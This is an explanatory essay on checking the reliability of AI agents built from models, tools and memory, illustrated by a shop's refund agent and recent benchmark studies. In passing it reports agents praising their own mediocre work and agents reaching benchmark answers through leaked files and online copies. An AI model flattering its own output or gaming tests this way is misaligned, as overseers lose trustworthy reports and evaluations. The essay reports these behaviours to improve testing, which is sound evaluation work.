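# Simple reliability checks for AI systems built from models, tools and memory

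## Systems built from a model, tools and memory

A composite AI system consists of at least one language model, the tools that the model can call, a memory that carries information from one step or session to the next, and ordinary code that joins the parts. Engineers often call this a "compound AI system". *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, describes it as a set of interacting components such as models, retrievers (which search for documents) and external tools. Coding assistants, research assistants and automated customer service commonly take this form. The system is an agent if the model chooses the next step itself instead of following a fixed script.

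People who run such a system usually use a few simple checks to find out whether it still works. They repeat requests, compare answers, test results against fixed conditions, watch the logs, inspect the memory, and rerun old tasks after a change. Each check catches only some failures, and none proves that a result is correct.

A language model by itself only turns text into text. It cannot open a database or move money, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness, the code that connects the model to tools and memory, builds the model's input from instructions, history and stored notes. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, with a tool's name and the values to pass to it, the harness runs the tool and adds the response to the next input. The request and response together are called a tool call. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization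 in LLM Agents*, a review of this kind of engineering, that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes to the system around the model rather than from changing the model. Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and model together, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

### One refund, step by step

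An online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. A customer's order, number 4471, contained a $40 kettle and a $25 wall clock, and she paid the $65 by card. Last week she wrote that the kettle leaked and the clock was fine. Today she writes: "Please refund the broken item from my last order." A good run goes like this.

1. The harness confirms her identity, fetches last week's message from memory, and passes it to the model with the shop's instructions and the new request.
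2. The model calls the order tool. The response lists both items, their prices, the card, and a delivery date twelve days ago.
3. The model calls the policy tool. The policy allows a full refund for a faulty item within 30 days of delivery, to the original means of payment.
4. The model proposes a refund of $40 for the kettle and asks the customer to confirm. She says yes.
5. The model calls the refund tool with the order number, the item and the amount. The payment service returns a success code, and the shop's database now shows a refund of $40.
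6. The model writes a closing message, and the harness saves a note of the refund in memory.

The trace is the ordered record of all this, including every model call, tool call, memory operation and timing. The final state is what the database holds afterwards, and it may not match the trace. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked", but the booking succeeded only if the database contains a reservation. In the shop, the message "I have refunded $40" is likewise no evidence that money moved. But if the agent issues a refund without the customer's agreement, the final state is correct and only the trace shows the missing step.

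The refund example is close to what researchers already test. The retail half of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, gives an agent databases of users, products and orders. The agent's written policy, quoted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires it to authenticate the customer, to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes, and not to make anything up. A sample run in *LifeMem* (2026) is similar to the refund example: the agent finds a user by name and zip code, fetches the order, requests a return of a kettle and a clock with the refund going to a credit card, and reports back. The example's six steps are also an ordinary length, since Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who surveyed practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 68% of deployed agents execute at most ten steps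 before a person intervenes.

### Why the refund agent is hard to monitor

A conventional refund program does the same thing every time it receives the same order, and when it breaks it often stops with an error. A single language model is less predictable, but a tester can compare its one output with an answer key. The refund agent may handle the same order differently each time, may fail without an error, and has no single output to check.

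The model's outputs vary between runs. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and that a task which passed once may fail on the next attempt. Suppose nine runs in ten refund only the kettle, but in the tenth the model takes "the broken item from my last order" to mean the whole order and refunds $65. A single test before launch will probably miss the fault, and so will an engineer's single attempt to reproduce it after a complaint. A system can therefore have good average accuracy and still be unreliable, because reliability means behaving correctly every time. Early errors also affect later steps. If the model picks the wrong item at the order lookup, every later step builds on that choice.

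A system can also fail when each of its parts works correctly. Suppose the order database stores a kettle's price as 4000, in cents, and the refund tool expects dollars. Both tools work as documented, the model copies the number correctly, and the customer receives $4,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. The refund agent would make the same mistake if the policy search returned last year's rules. Testing the refund agent's components one at a time would reveal neither problem.

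The shop's agent can also fail because of changes its developers didn't make. One company owns the model, another owns the payment service, and the legal department owns the policy page. If the lawyers move the 30-day limit into a table and the search tool drops tables, the agent loses the limit even though its own code hasn't changed. Model upgrades carry the same risk. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running beside new ones because a newer model can break a working process.

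Even a company that owns every part of a system can miss such a change. For about two months in early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Three changes to the harness caused the problems; the models were not at fault, as Willison (2026) stressed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A change on March 4 lowered the default amount of reasoning; according to The Decoder, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Another, on March 26, was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session, but a bug made the harness clear it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. Anthropic reported that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026)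 lists three reasons: staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

The last difficulty is that live requests often have no oracle, meaning no reliable way to tell whether an output is correct. This seems to me the deepest of the four because better engineering does not remove it.

An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct, such as a known answer, a rule or a human judge. Benchmarks include one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that in τ-bench, a program compares the final database with a target state fixed in advance. Even a target prepared this way can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor benchmark where the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and served the user better than the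 designers had foreseen, but failed the test as written. The shop has no target for the customer with the leaking kettle, because it relies on the agent to work out that the right answer is $40 to her card.

A supervisor could read the messages, the order and the policy and decide, but that takes about as much work as handling the refund by hand. Even so, 74% of deployed agents in the study by Pan and colleagues relied primarily on human evaluation, and 75% of teams went without formal benchmarks. A cheaper substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output or trace of another system. Anthropic recommends calibrating such judges against human graders to keep them accurate, and also notes that their verdicts can vary from one grading to the next. Anthropic also found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer finds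 it plainly mediocre. A judge built on the same model as the refund agent may well misread "the broken item" in the same way and approve the $65.

### What 150 incidents add

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports from composite systems and sorted them into 23 failure modes in five categories. The last column of the table shows how one frequent mode from each category would look in the refund example.

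| Category | Incidents | A frequent mode | What it could look like in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 38 (25.3%) | Outdated search index | The policy search returns last year's rules |
| Generation | 31 (20.7%) | Invented content when the input is noisy | The reply cites a refund clause that does not exist |
| Tool | 29 (19.3%) | Timeouts that spread | The payment service hangs and other customers wait |
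| Orchestration | 28 (18.7%) | Endless retries | The harness resubmits a rejected refund all weekend |
| Integration | 24 (16.0%) | Data types that change between parts | The text "40,00" becomes the number 4000 |

One of the retrieval incidents was a silent failure, because no component raised an error. Many search tools turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In this case, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, but the tool still used the old one for queries. The average similarity between query and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The tool kept returning its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

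Paul and Nandy's data do not fully support their conclusion that composite systems fail at the boundaries between components and not within them, because their method builds in part of that result. They included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, then classified it by the boundary where the failure began. They also required a documented root cause and either an effect that users could see or an alert to the engineers on call, so failures that nobody noticed or explained are missing. Of the 150 reports, 97 come from public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, with a lean toward two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 are anonymized reports from a small number of companies, and outsiders cannot check them. Because successful runs were not counted, the percentages describe the mix of causes in this collection,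 not the failure rate of any system. Pan and colleagues likewise treat incident stories in general as useful for listing causes but not for estimating rates.

The paper also appears to be a workshop paper rather than a main conference paper, although a footer on its first page names the main proceedings of ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Paul and Nandy labeled their slides "AIWILD Workshop", which almost certainly refers to the Agents in the Wild workshop (2026). That workshop has no archival proceedings and tells contributors to use the conference's style file, which is probably where the footer came from.

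Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from the records of 40 open-source agent projects, and did not require that a fault involve two AI components. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was mismatched data schemas, where one part produces data in a shape that the next does not accept. Drift in outside software dependencies followed at 21.9%. Most of these faults come from frameworks and many are installation problems, so the sample is weak evidence about live customer service. Still, two studies with different selection rules both found many faults where parts connect, and a shop that tests each part of its refund agent separately would miss many of them.

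### Cheaper questions

After each run, the shop wants to know whether the refund was right. Without an oracle, it has to use an easier question that usually has the same answer, which is why the checks count as heuristics. Checking that the refund was no more than the customer paid takes one line of code and catches the $4,000 refund, but it misses the $65 refund because she did pay $65. A stricter check, that the refund equals the price of one item, catches the $65 refund but raises a false alarm when a manager has rightly approved $45 to cover return postage. Every check's answer will sometimes differ from the answer to the real question, and the check's value depends on how often that happens.

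The simplest check is to run a request with a known answer many times and count the correct results. If the answer is not known, a tester can run the request several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of correctness. Ordinary code can test tool results and final states against an invariant, a condition that every correct result must satisfy, such as a refund staying within its limit. Engineers can log traces and set alarms on figures like the share of requests that end in a refund. They can also compare a stored note with the original message to catch errors, such as a leaking kettle recorded as a leaking clock. After a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, a regression check runs a fixed set of old requests through the new version and compares the results with the earlier ones. Finally, engineers can test the checks themselves by fault injection, which means introducing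 a fault on purpose, such as giving the agent last year's policy, and seeing whether any alarm goes off.

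## Reliability, accuracy and repeated runs

A system's accuracy is the share of runs that end correctly across all the tasks in a test. Its reliability includes whether it gives the same result when the same order comes in twice, whether it can handle a slow tool, and whether its failures stay small. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, define reliability as performance and containment "under stated conditions over a stated interval". Under their scheme, one failed safety requirement blocks an agent's reliability certificate even if its average score is high. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, also list consistency and robustness separately from skill with tools.

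### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents on ten old requests whose right answers it knows. Agent A solves eight of them every time and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each of the ten on 80% of its attempts. If the shop runs each request only once, both agents will score about eight out of ten, and the shop can't tell them apart. But Agent A's failures are much easier to handle. If the two requests it fails both involve gift cards, an engineer can send gift-card refunds to a person. Agent B's failures follow no such pattern, so any customer's request may fail.

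Running each task several times distinguishes the two. The measure pass^k, from τ-bench, is the probability that a system succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If five customers send the same kind of refund request, pass^5 is the chance that all five get the right refund. Agent A's pass^5 is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.80, while Agent B's is 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

A second measure is based only on whether the outcome is the same each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, calls it outcome consistency. If a task succeeds with probability p, its pass-or-fail result has variance p(1−p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The task's score is 1 minus the ratio of its variance to this maximum, which is 1 − 4p(1−p), or (2p−1)². A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and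 one that passes half the time scores 0. The agent's score is the mean over all tasks, which is 1 for Agent A and 0.6² = 0.36 for Agent B.

An agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard that accompanies the study, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of its runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent succeeds on 50.3% of its runs but has an outcome consistency of 0.55.

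### Estimating the measures from a few runs

A tester can only estimate p from the share of runs that passed. Putting that estimate into (2p−1)² gives a score that is too high by 4p(1−p)/n on average, where n is the number of runs per task, so an unsteady agent looks steadier than it is. For Agent B with five runs, the excess is 0.64/5, or about 0.13, so the score averages about 0.49 when the true value is 0.36. This happens because Agent B passes all five runs by chance on about a third of the tasks, and each of those tasks scores 1. With 20 runs, the average score falls to 0.39. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of runs.

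The Princeton team accepts this bias because it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate a wider population. The formula in its earlier preprint had a worse fault. It divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, but computed the two in slightly different ways. With five runs, the ratio was always 1.25 unless all five passed or all five failed, so the score became negative and the program set it to zero. A task with four passes out of five scored 0, the same as one with three. Four readers reported the mistake, and the published version uses (2p−1)². Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

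pass^k can be estimated without such a bias. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five runs, four successes and k = 3, there are ten groups of three, and four of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate of 4/5 gives 0.51 instead. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler method, raising the observed success rate to the power k. For Agent B with five runs, it would put pass^5 at about 0.48 on average, when the true value is 0.33. The unbiased estimator only works when k is no larger than n, so five runs give no direct estimate of pass^20.

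Despite its similar name, pass@k measures almost the opposite. It is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, estimated by 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). In the same five runs with one failure, every group of three includes a success, so pass@3 is 1 while pass^3 is 0.4.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
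| Outcome consistency, true value | 1 | 0.36 |
| Outcome consistency, average estimate from five runs | 1 | 0.49 |

pass@k suits work in which someone can test every attempt and keep a good one, such as code with a thorough test suite. The shop cannot issue five refunds and keep the best. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of calls to software services, prefers pass^5 on this ground: an agent whose calls change outside systems gets no free retries. The choice can alter the picture a good deal. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 15 of them all three times.

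### What a clean record allows

If the refund agent handles n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero. An agent with failure rate f has probability (1−f)^n of a clean record, so the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is the solution to (1−f)^n = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 1% after 300 clean runs, and about 14% after 20. Five clean runs are very weak evidence of reliability, because the exact limit is 45%. The approximation is poor for so few runs, and 3/n would give 60%.

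The agent that misreads "the broken item" once in ten runs would pass a five-run test 59% of the time. The shop would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one $65 refund. If the shop handles a thousand refunds a day, even a 1% error limit allows ten wrong ones.

The 3/n rule covers only the conditions of the test. Three hundred replays of the kettle order give no information about gift cards.

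### Fifty steps at 99%

A simple calculation suggests that long tasks will often fail even when each step is reliable. If each step works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 steps of a task work is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The six-step refund would succeed 94% of the time. To finish 50 steps with 95% probability, an agent would need about 99.9% reliability on each step.

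The calculation assumes that every step has the same success rate, that the task needs all of them, that no errors are repaired, and that failures are independent. The third assumption is often false for real agents. For example, an agent that looks up order 4417 by mistake may notice that the response describes another customer's order, and look up 4471 instead. If it catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the effective failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The original estimate is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that can recover, sometimes by a wide margin. However, errors in some steps can't be repaired, often including the call that sends money.

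Steps also don't fail independently, because they share causes. If the payment service, the order database and the policy search all run on one server, they all fail when it goes down and otherwise all work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain does too, because the failures fall in the same runs. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, the chain would succeed only half the time. A 99% per-step success rate is therefore consistent with a chain success rate anywhere from 50% to 99%.

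Backups and double checks help less when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If both reviewers are copies of one model that misreads the customer's message in the same way, close to 10% do. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are independent, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. The 3/n rule needs the same caution, because 300 runs in one afternoon share one model version and one copy of the policy, and a fault in either could have affected all of them or none.

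### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

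In practice it often does not. Rabanser and colleagues list three causes, all in the servers' arithmetic. Computers round after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server also handles many customers' requests in one batch, whose size depends on traffic, and it may schedule the parallel parts of a calculation differently each time. Either can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The outputs then diverge, since each later token depends on the earlier ones.

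An agent amplifies small differences in a model's output, because changing one word in a search query can bring back a different document. Tools add variation too, when a web page changes or a service times out. In simulated customer service, the customer is usually also a model and may answer the same question differently in two runs. Users cannot always set the temperature. The reasoning models in the Princeton study, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no such setting.

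Which failures to count depends on what the test is meant to measure. Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs that failed because a test account ran out of credit or the test environment crashed, since they want to measure the agent alone. The shop should count such failures, because the customer goes without a refund whichever part broke.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, taken from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and other fields where failures can kill people. They measure them with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

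| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p−1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the shares of each type of action are between runs |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | Spread of cost, time and calls between runs; an average spread of 20% gives 0.82 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool faults, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
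| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed date formats |
| | Paraphrases | The same ratio with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
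| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, where there was one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline half of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. Every model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the setting existed. The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls at a rate of 20%. After each task,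 the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Part of this difference comes from how reliability is scored. On Princeton University's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, and the robustness metrics compare an agent only with itself, so a weak agent starts with a high reliability score and has less room to improve. Twenty-six airline tasks is also a small sample for ranking 15 models.

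Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the leaderboard. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85, much nearer to Agent A's 1 than to the 0.49 that five runs of Agent B would show. Its results still vary noticeably. An agent would get about the same score if one run in five had the opposite outcome from the others on 23% of its tasks. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests this may be because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

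Rewording requests lowered scores more than injecting tool faults did. Across the 15 agents, the median score is 0.87 for reworded requests, 0.96 for changed formats and 1.00 for injected faults. Most of the leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, probably because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to a different search. Both the fault test and the paraphrase test have a weakness. The fault injector, as printed in the appendix, retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the injected faults would remain after those retries, so agents faced a fault on roughly 2% of calls instead of 20%. One printed paraphrase turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into one that names Paris, which makes the task easier.

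Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination, which measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, did not improve with it. Discrimination scores on the leaderboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. That agent's confidence is nearly useless for deciding which of its answers a person should review, even if it estimates its average success rate quite well. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only high-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random.

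Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

While revising the study, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in three ways: through a file in their working directory, through file paths that named the benchmark, and through copies online. The published version blocks all three. It also adds newer models. These were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

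### Two objections

Reliability needs separate study because two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can behave as differently as Agents A and B. A sufficiently capable agent might make such study unnecessary, and Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from that level and that benchmarks get harder as models improve.

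At a given accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same success rate, as with Agent B. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The critic is right to the extent that high accuracy guarantees high consistency, but it does not guarantee a high pass^k when k is large. At 99% accuracy, pass^50 could still be as low as 0.61, and the shop may well see fifty similar requests in a day.

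Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't return the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a rigid one. The team replies that users can leave out or reweight any dimension that conflicts with their purpose, such as the consistency of action sequences. This seems right for the refund agent. It doesn't matter whether the agent reads the policy or the order first, as long as it asks the customer before sending the money, and testing that condition directly is more useful than scoring how similar its runs are.

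### Results on newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 show that real agents fall between Agents A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including retail refunds, and checked the database after every run. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. With a 66.5% chance of success on every task, like Agent B, it would have had a pass^20 of about 0.03%. It is much closer to Agent A, because the tasks it solved every time account for 47.5 of its 66.5 percentage points, and those it solved only sometimes account for the other 19. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, behaves more like Agent B. It succeeded in 51.7% of its runs and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

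The same split appears in *APIFlow-Bench*, which ran 467 tasks five times each. For the leading models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below average accuracy. The gap was larger for two small models, at 14.6 points for GPT-5-mini and 26.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that newer models repeat their successes more often on every benchmark it tested except the medical one, HealthBench.

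The studies measure different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the Princeton finding. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts repeated success only on tasks that a model can solve, while the Princeton score also includes tasks that an agent always fails. When a better model starts to solve a hard task some of the time, its accuracy rises but its outcome consistency on that task falls, even if it has become more consistent on the tasks it could already do. This probably means that the best new models are more dependable on tasks they have mastered, and that every improvement also adds tasks they can solve only some of the time.

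Accuracy and reliability can favor different models, as they do for the two current leaders on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming work in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra on 36. A programmer who can test several attempts is better served by Opus, while one who needs the first attempt to be right has reason to prefer Astra.

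Repeating a test does not expose every weakness. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that contained hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts at each. All 13 models that ran four times had more tasks that they failed on every attempt than tasks that they failed on only some. An agent that fails the same way every time looks consistent, and repeating only clean tasks will not reveal failures caused by hazards.

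### How many runs

Recent studies run each task between three times, as in *DMAIC-Bench*, and twenty times, as Li and colleagues do, but most often five. Five runs are enough to show that a problem exists. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times on 108 professional tasks, and between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the configuration, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. They also cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in which the overall score varied by up to 6 points depending on which run was used. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend pass^k as a pessimistic bound.

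A steady overall score doesn't show that a model performs consistently on each task. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's total score stayed within 0.4 points from round to round, the most stable of any model, but its results varied the most across repeated runs of the same task. Its good and bad runs canceled out in the average, but a customer who gets only one run may get a bad one.

Claims about rare failures and comparisons between similar systems need far more runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest writing a test's pass mark as a rate, such as success in at least 95% of runs. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate for one task takes 59 runs with no failures. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that the larger of two models kept a real advantage on later data. That advantage was only 0.44 times the standard deviation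 between identical runs, so detecting it would take about 82 runs of each model.

The runs must also start from the same state. Li and colleagues reset the database and open a separate tool session for every attempt. If the shop skipped the reset, the kettle would already be refunded when the second run on order 4471 began. A correct agent would then refuse to pay again, and the test would record a failure.

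## Agreement between answers as evidence of correctness

When the shop has no answer key, it can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. It can repeat the question to the refund agent exactly, reword it, or put it to another company's model. If the answers match, the refund goes ahead; otherwise, a person looks at the request.

Majority voting works well for the agent that misreads "the broken item" once in ten runs. Suppose the harness asks the model for the refund amount five times before it calls the refund tool. The majority answer will be the incorrect $65 only if the model misreads the phrase at least three times, which happens on 0.9% of requests, compared with 10% for a single answer. But a model that always misreads the phrase will answer $65 all five times, and the incorrect refund will pass the check.

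Outcome consistency also compares runs, but only after the tester knows whether each one succeeded. Some researchers study the coherence of a model's answers as a goal in itself. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare pairs of dates, places and relatives, and counted the answers that contradicted the rest. No model avoided contradictions on every task. The researchers also point out that a model could place every country at the North Pole without contradicting itself. The agreement check depends on the further assumption that steady answers are usually correct.

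Comparing a model's answers to the same question began as a way to raise accuracy. In self-consistency voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT, from the same year, compares an answer with other samples from the same model and treats claims as suspect if the samples don't support them. Semantic entropy, also from 2023, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers that all mean "$40" have an entropy of 0, and an even split between $40 and $65 has an entropy of 0.69. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that the original voting method was never meant to measure confidence, and that engineers adopted it for that purpose later.

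### Why agreement should signal correctness

The argument for the check is that correct runs agree because a question usually has one right answer, while wrong runs seldom match because errors have many causes and lead to many different answers. An answer that recurs across runs is therefore probably right.

If errors are independent, agreement between answers considerably raises the chance that they are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question and answers each question five times. On a yes-or-no question, the most common answer is right about 68% of the time (0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, the chances of three, four and five right answers). If there are three equally likely wrong answers, the wrong votes are split between them, and the most common answer is right 81% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, all five answers are right 7.8% of the time and all five are wrong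 1.0% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in 88% of cases. With three equally likely wrong answers, a unanimous answer is right in 99.8% of cases.

Another model with 60% accuracy might answer the same 60% of the questions correctly on every run and repeat the same wrong answer to each of the others. The majority answer is then right on 60% of the questions, no better than a single run. All five answers agree on every question, so agreement doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

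Agent A always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two. If it gives the same wrong answer each time it fails a task, it is close to this second model, and this check would miss its failures because the answers agree.

### Errors that repeat

Real models make errors of both kinds. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. For each science or trivia question, they took a model's answer at temperature zero, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and used software to check whether the answers meant the same thing. They counted a self-consistent error if all 16 matched and the answer was wrong.

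They then tested how well several methods tell wrong answers from right ones. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one test and all self-consistent errors in the other. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

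| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

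The result for semantic entropy follows in part from the definition of a self-consistent error, which requires all the samples to agree. The entropy of such an error is therefore close to zero, and hardly any right answer can have lower entropy. Some right answers vary a little and so look more suspect than the errors, which is how the method's score can fall below 0.5. The drop in the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't force it. The classifiers do best, but they need a set of labeled answers to train on and access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from another company usually don't have.

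Tan and colleagues also counted errors across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. These models date from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for current ones. If it does, checking for agreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that methods for detecting errors respond to consistency rather than correctness. They tested 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024, with several versions of each prompt. They compared four detection scores, one adapted from SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, the average score differed significantly between answers that were stable across prompts and answers that weren't.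 It differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only 6. None of those 6 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which the models mostly repeated their errors. Their claim is too strong as stated, since the scores did differ by correctness in half of the combinations. Comparing averages is also a poor way to judge how well a score sorts individual answers, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge.

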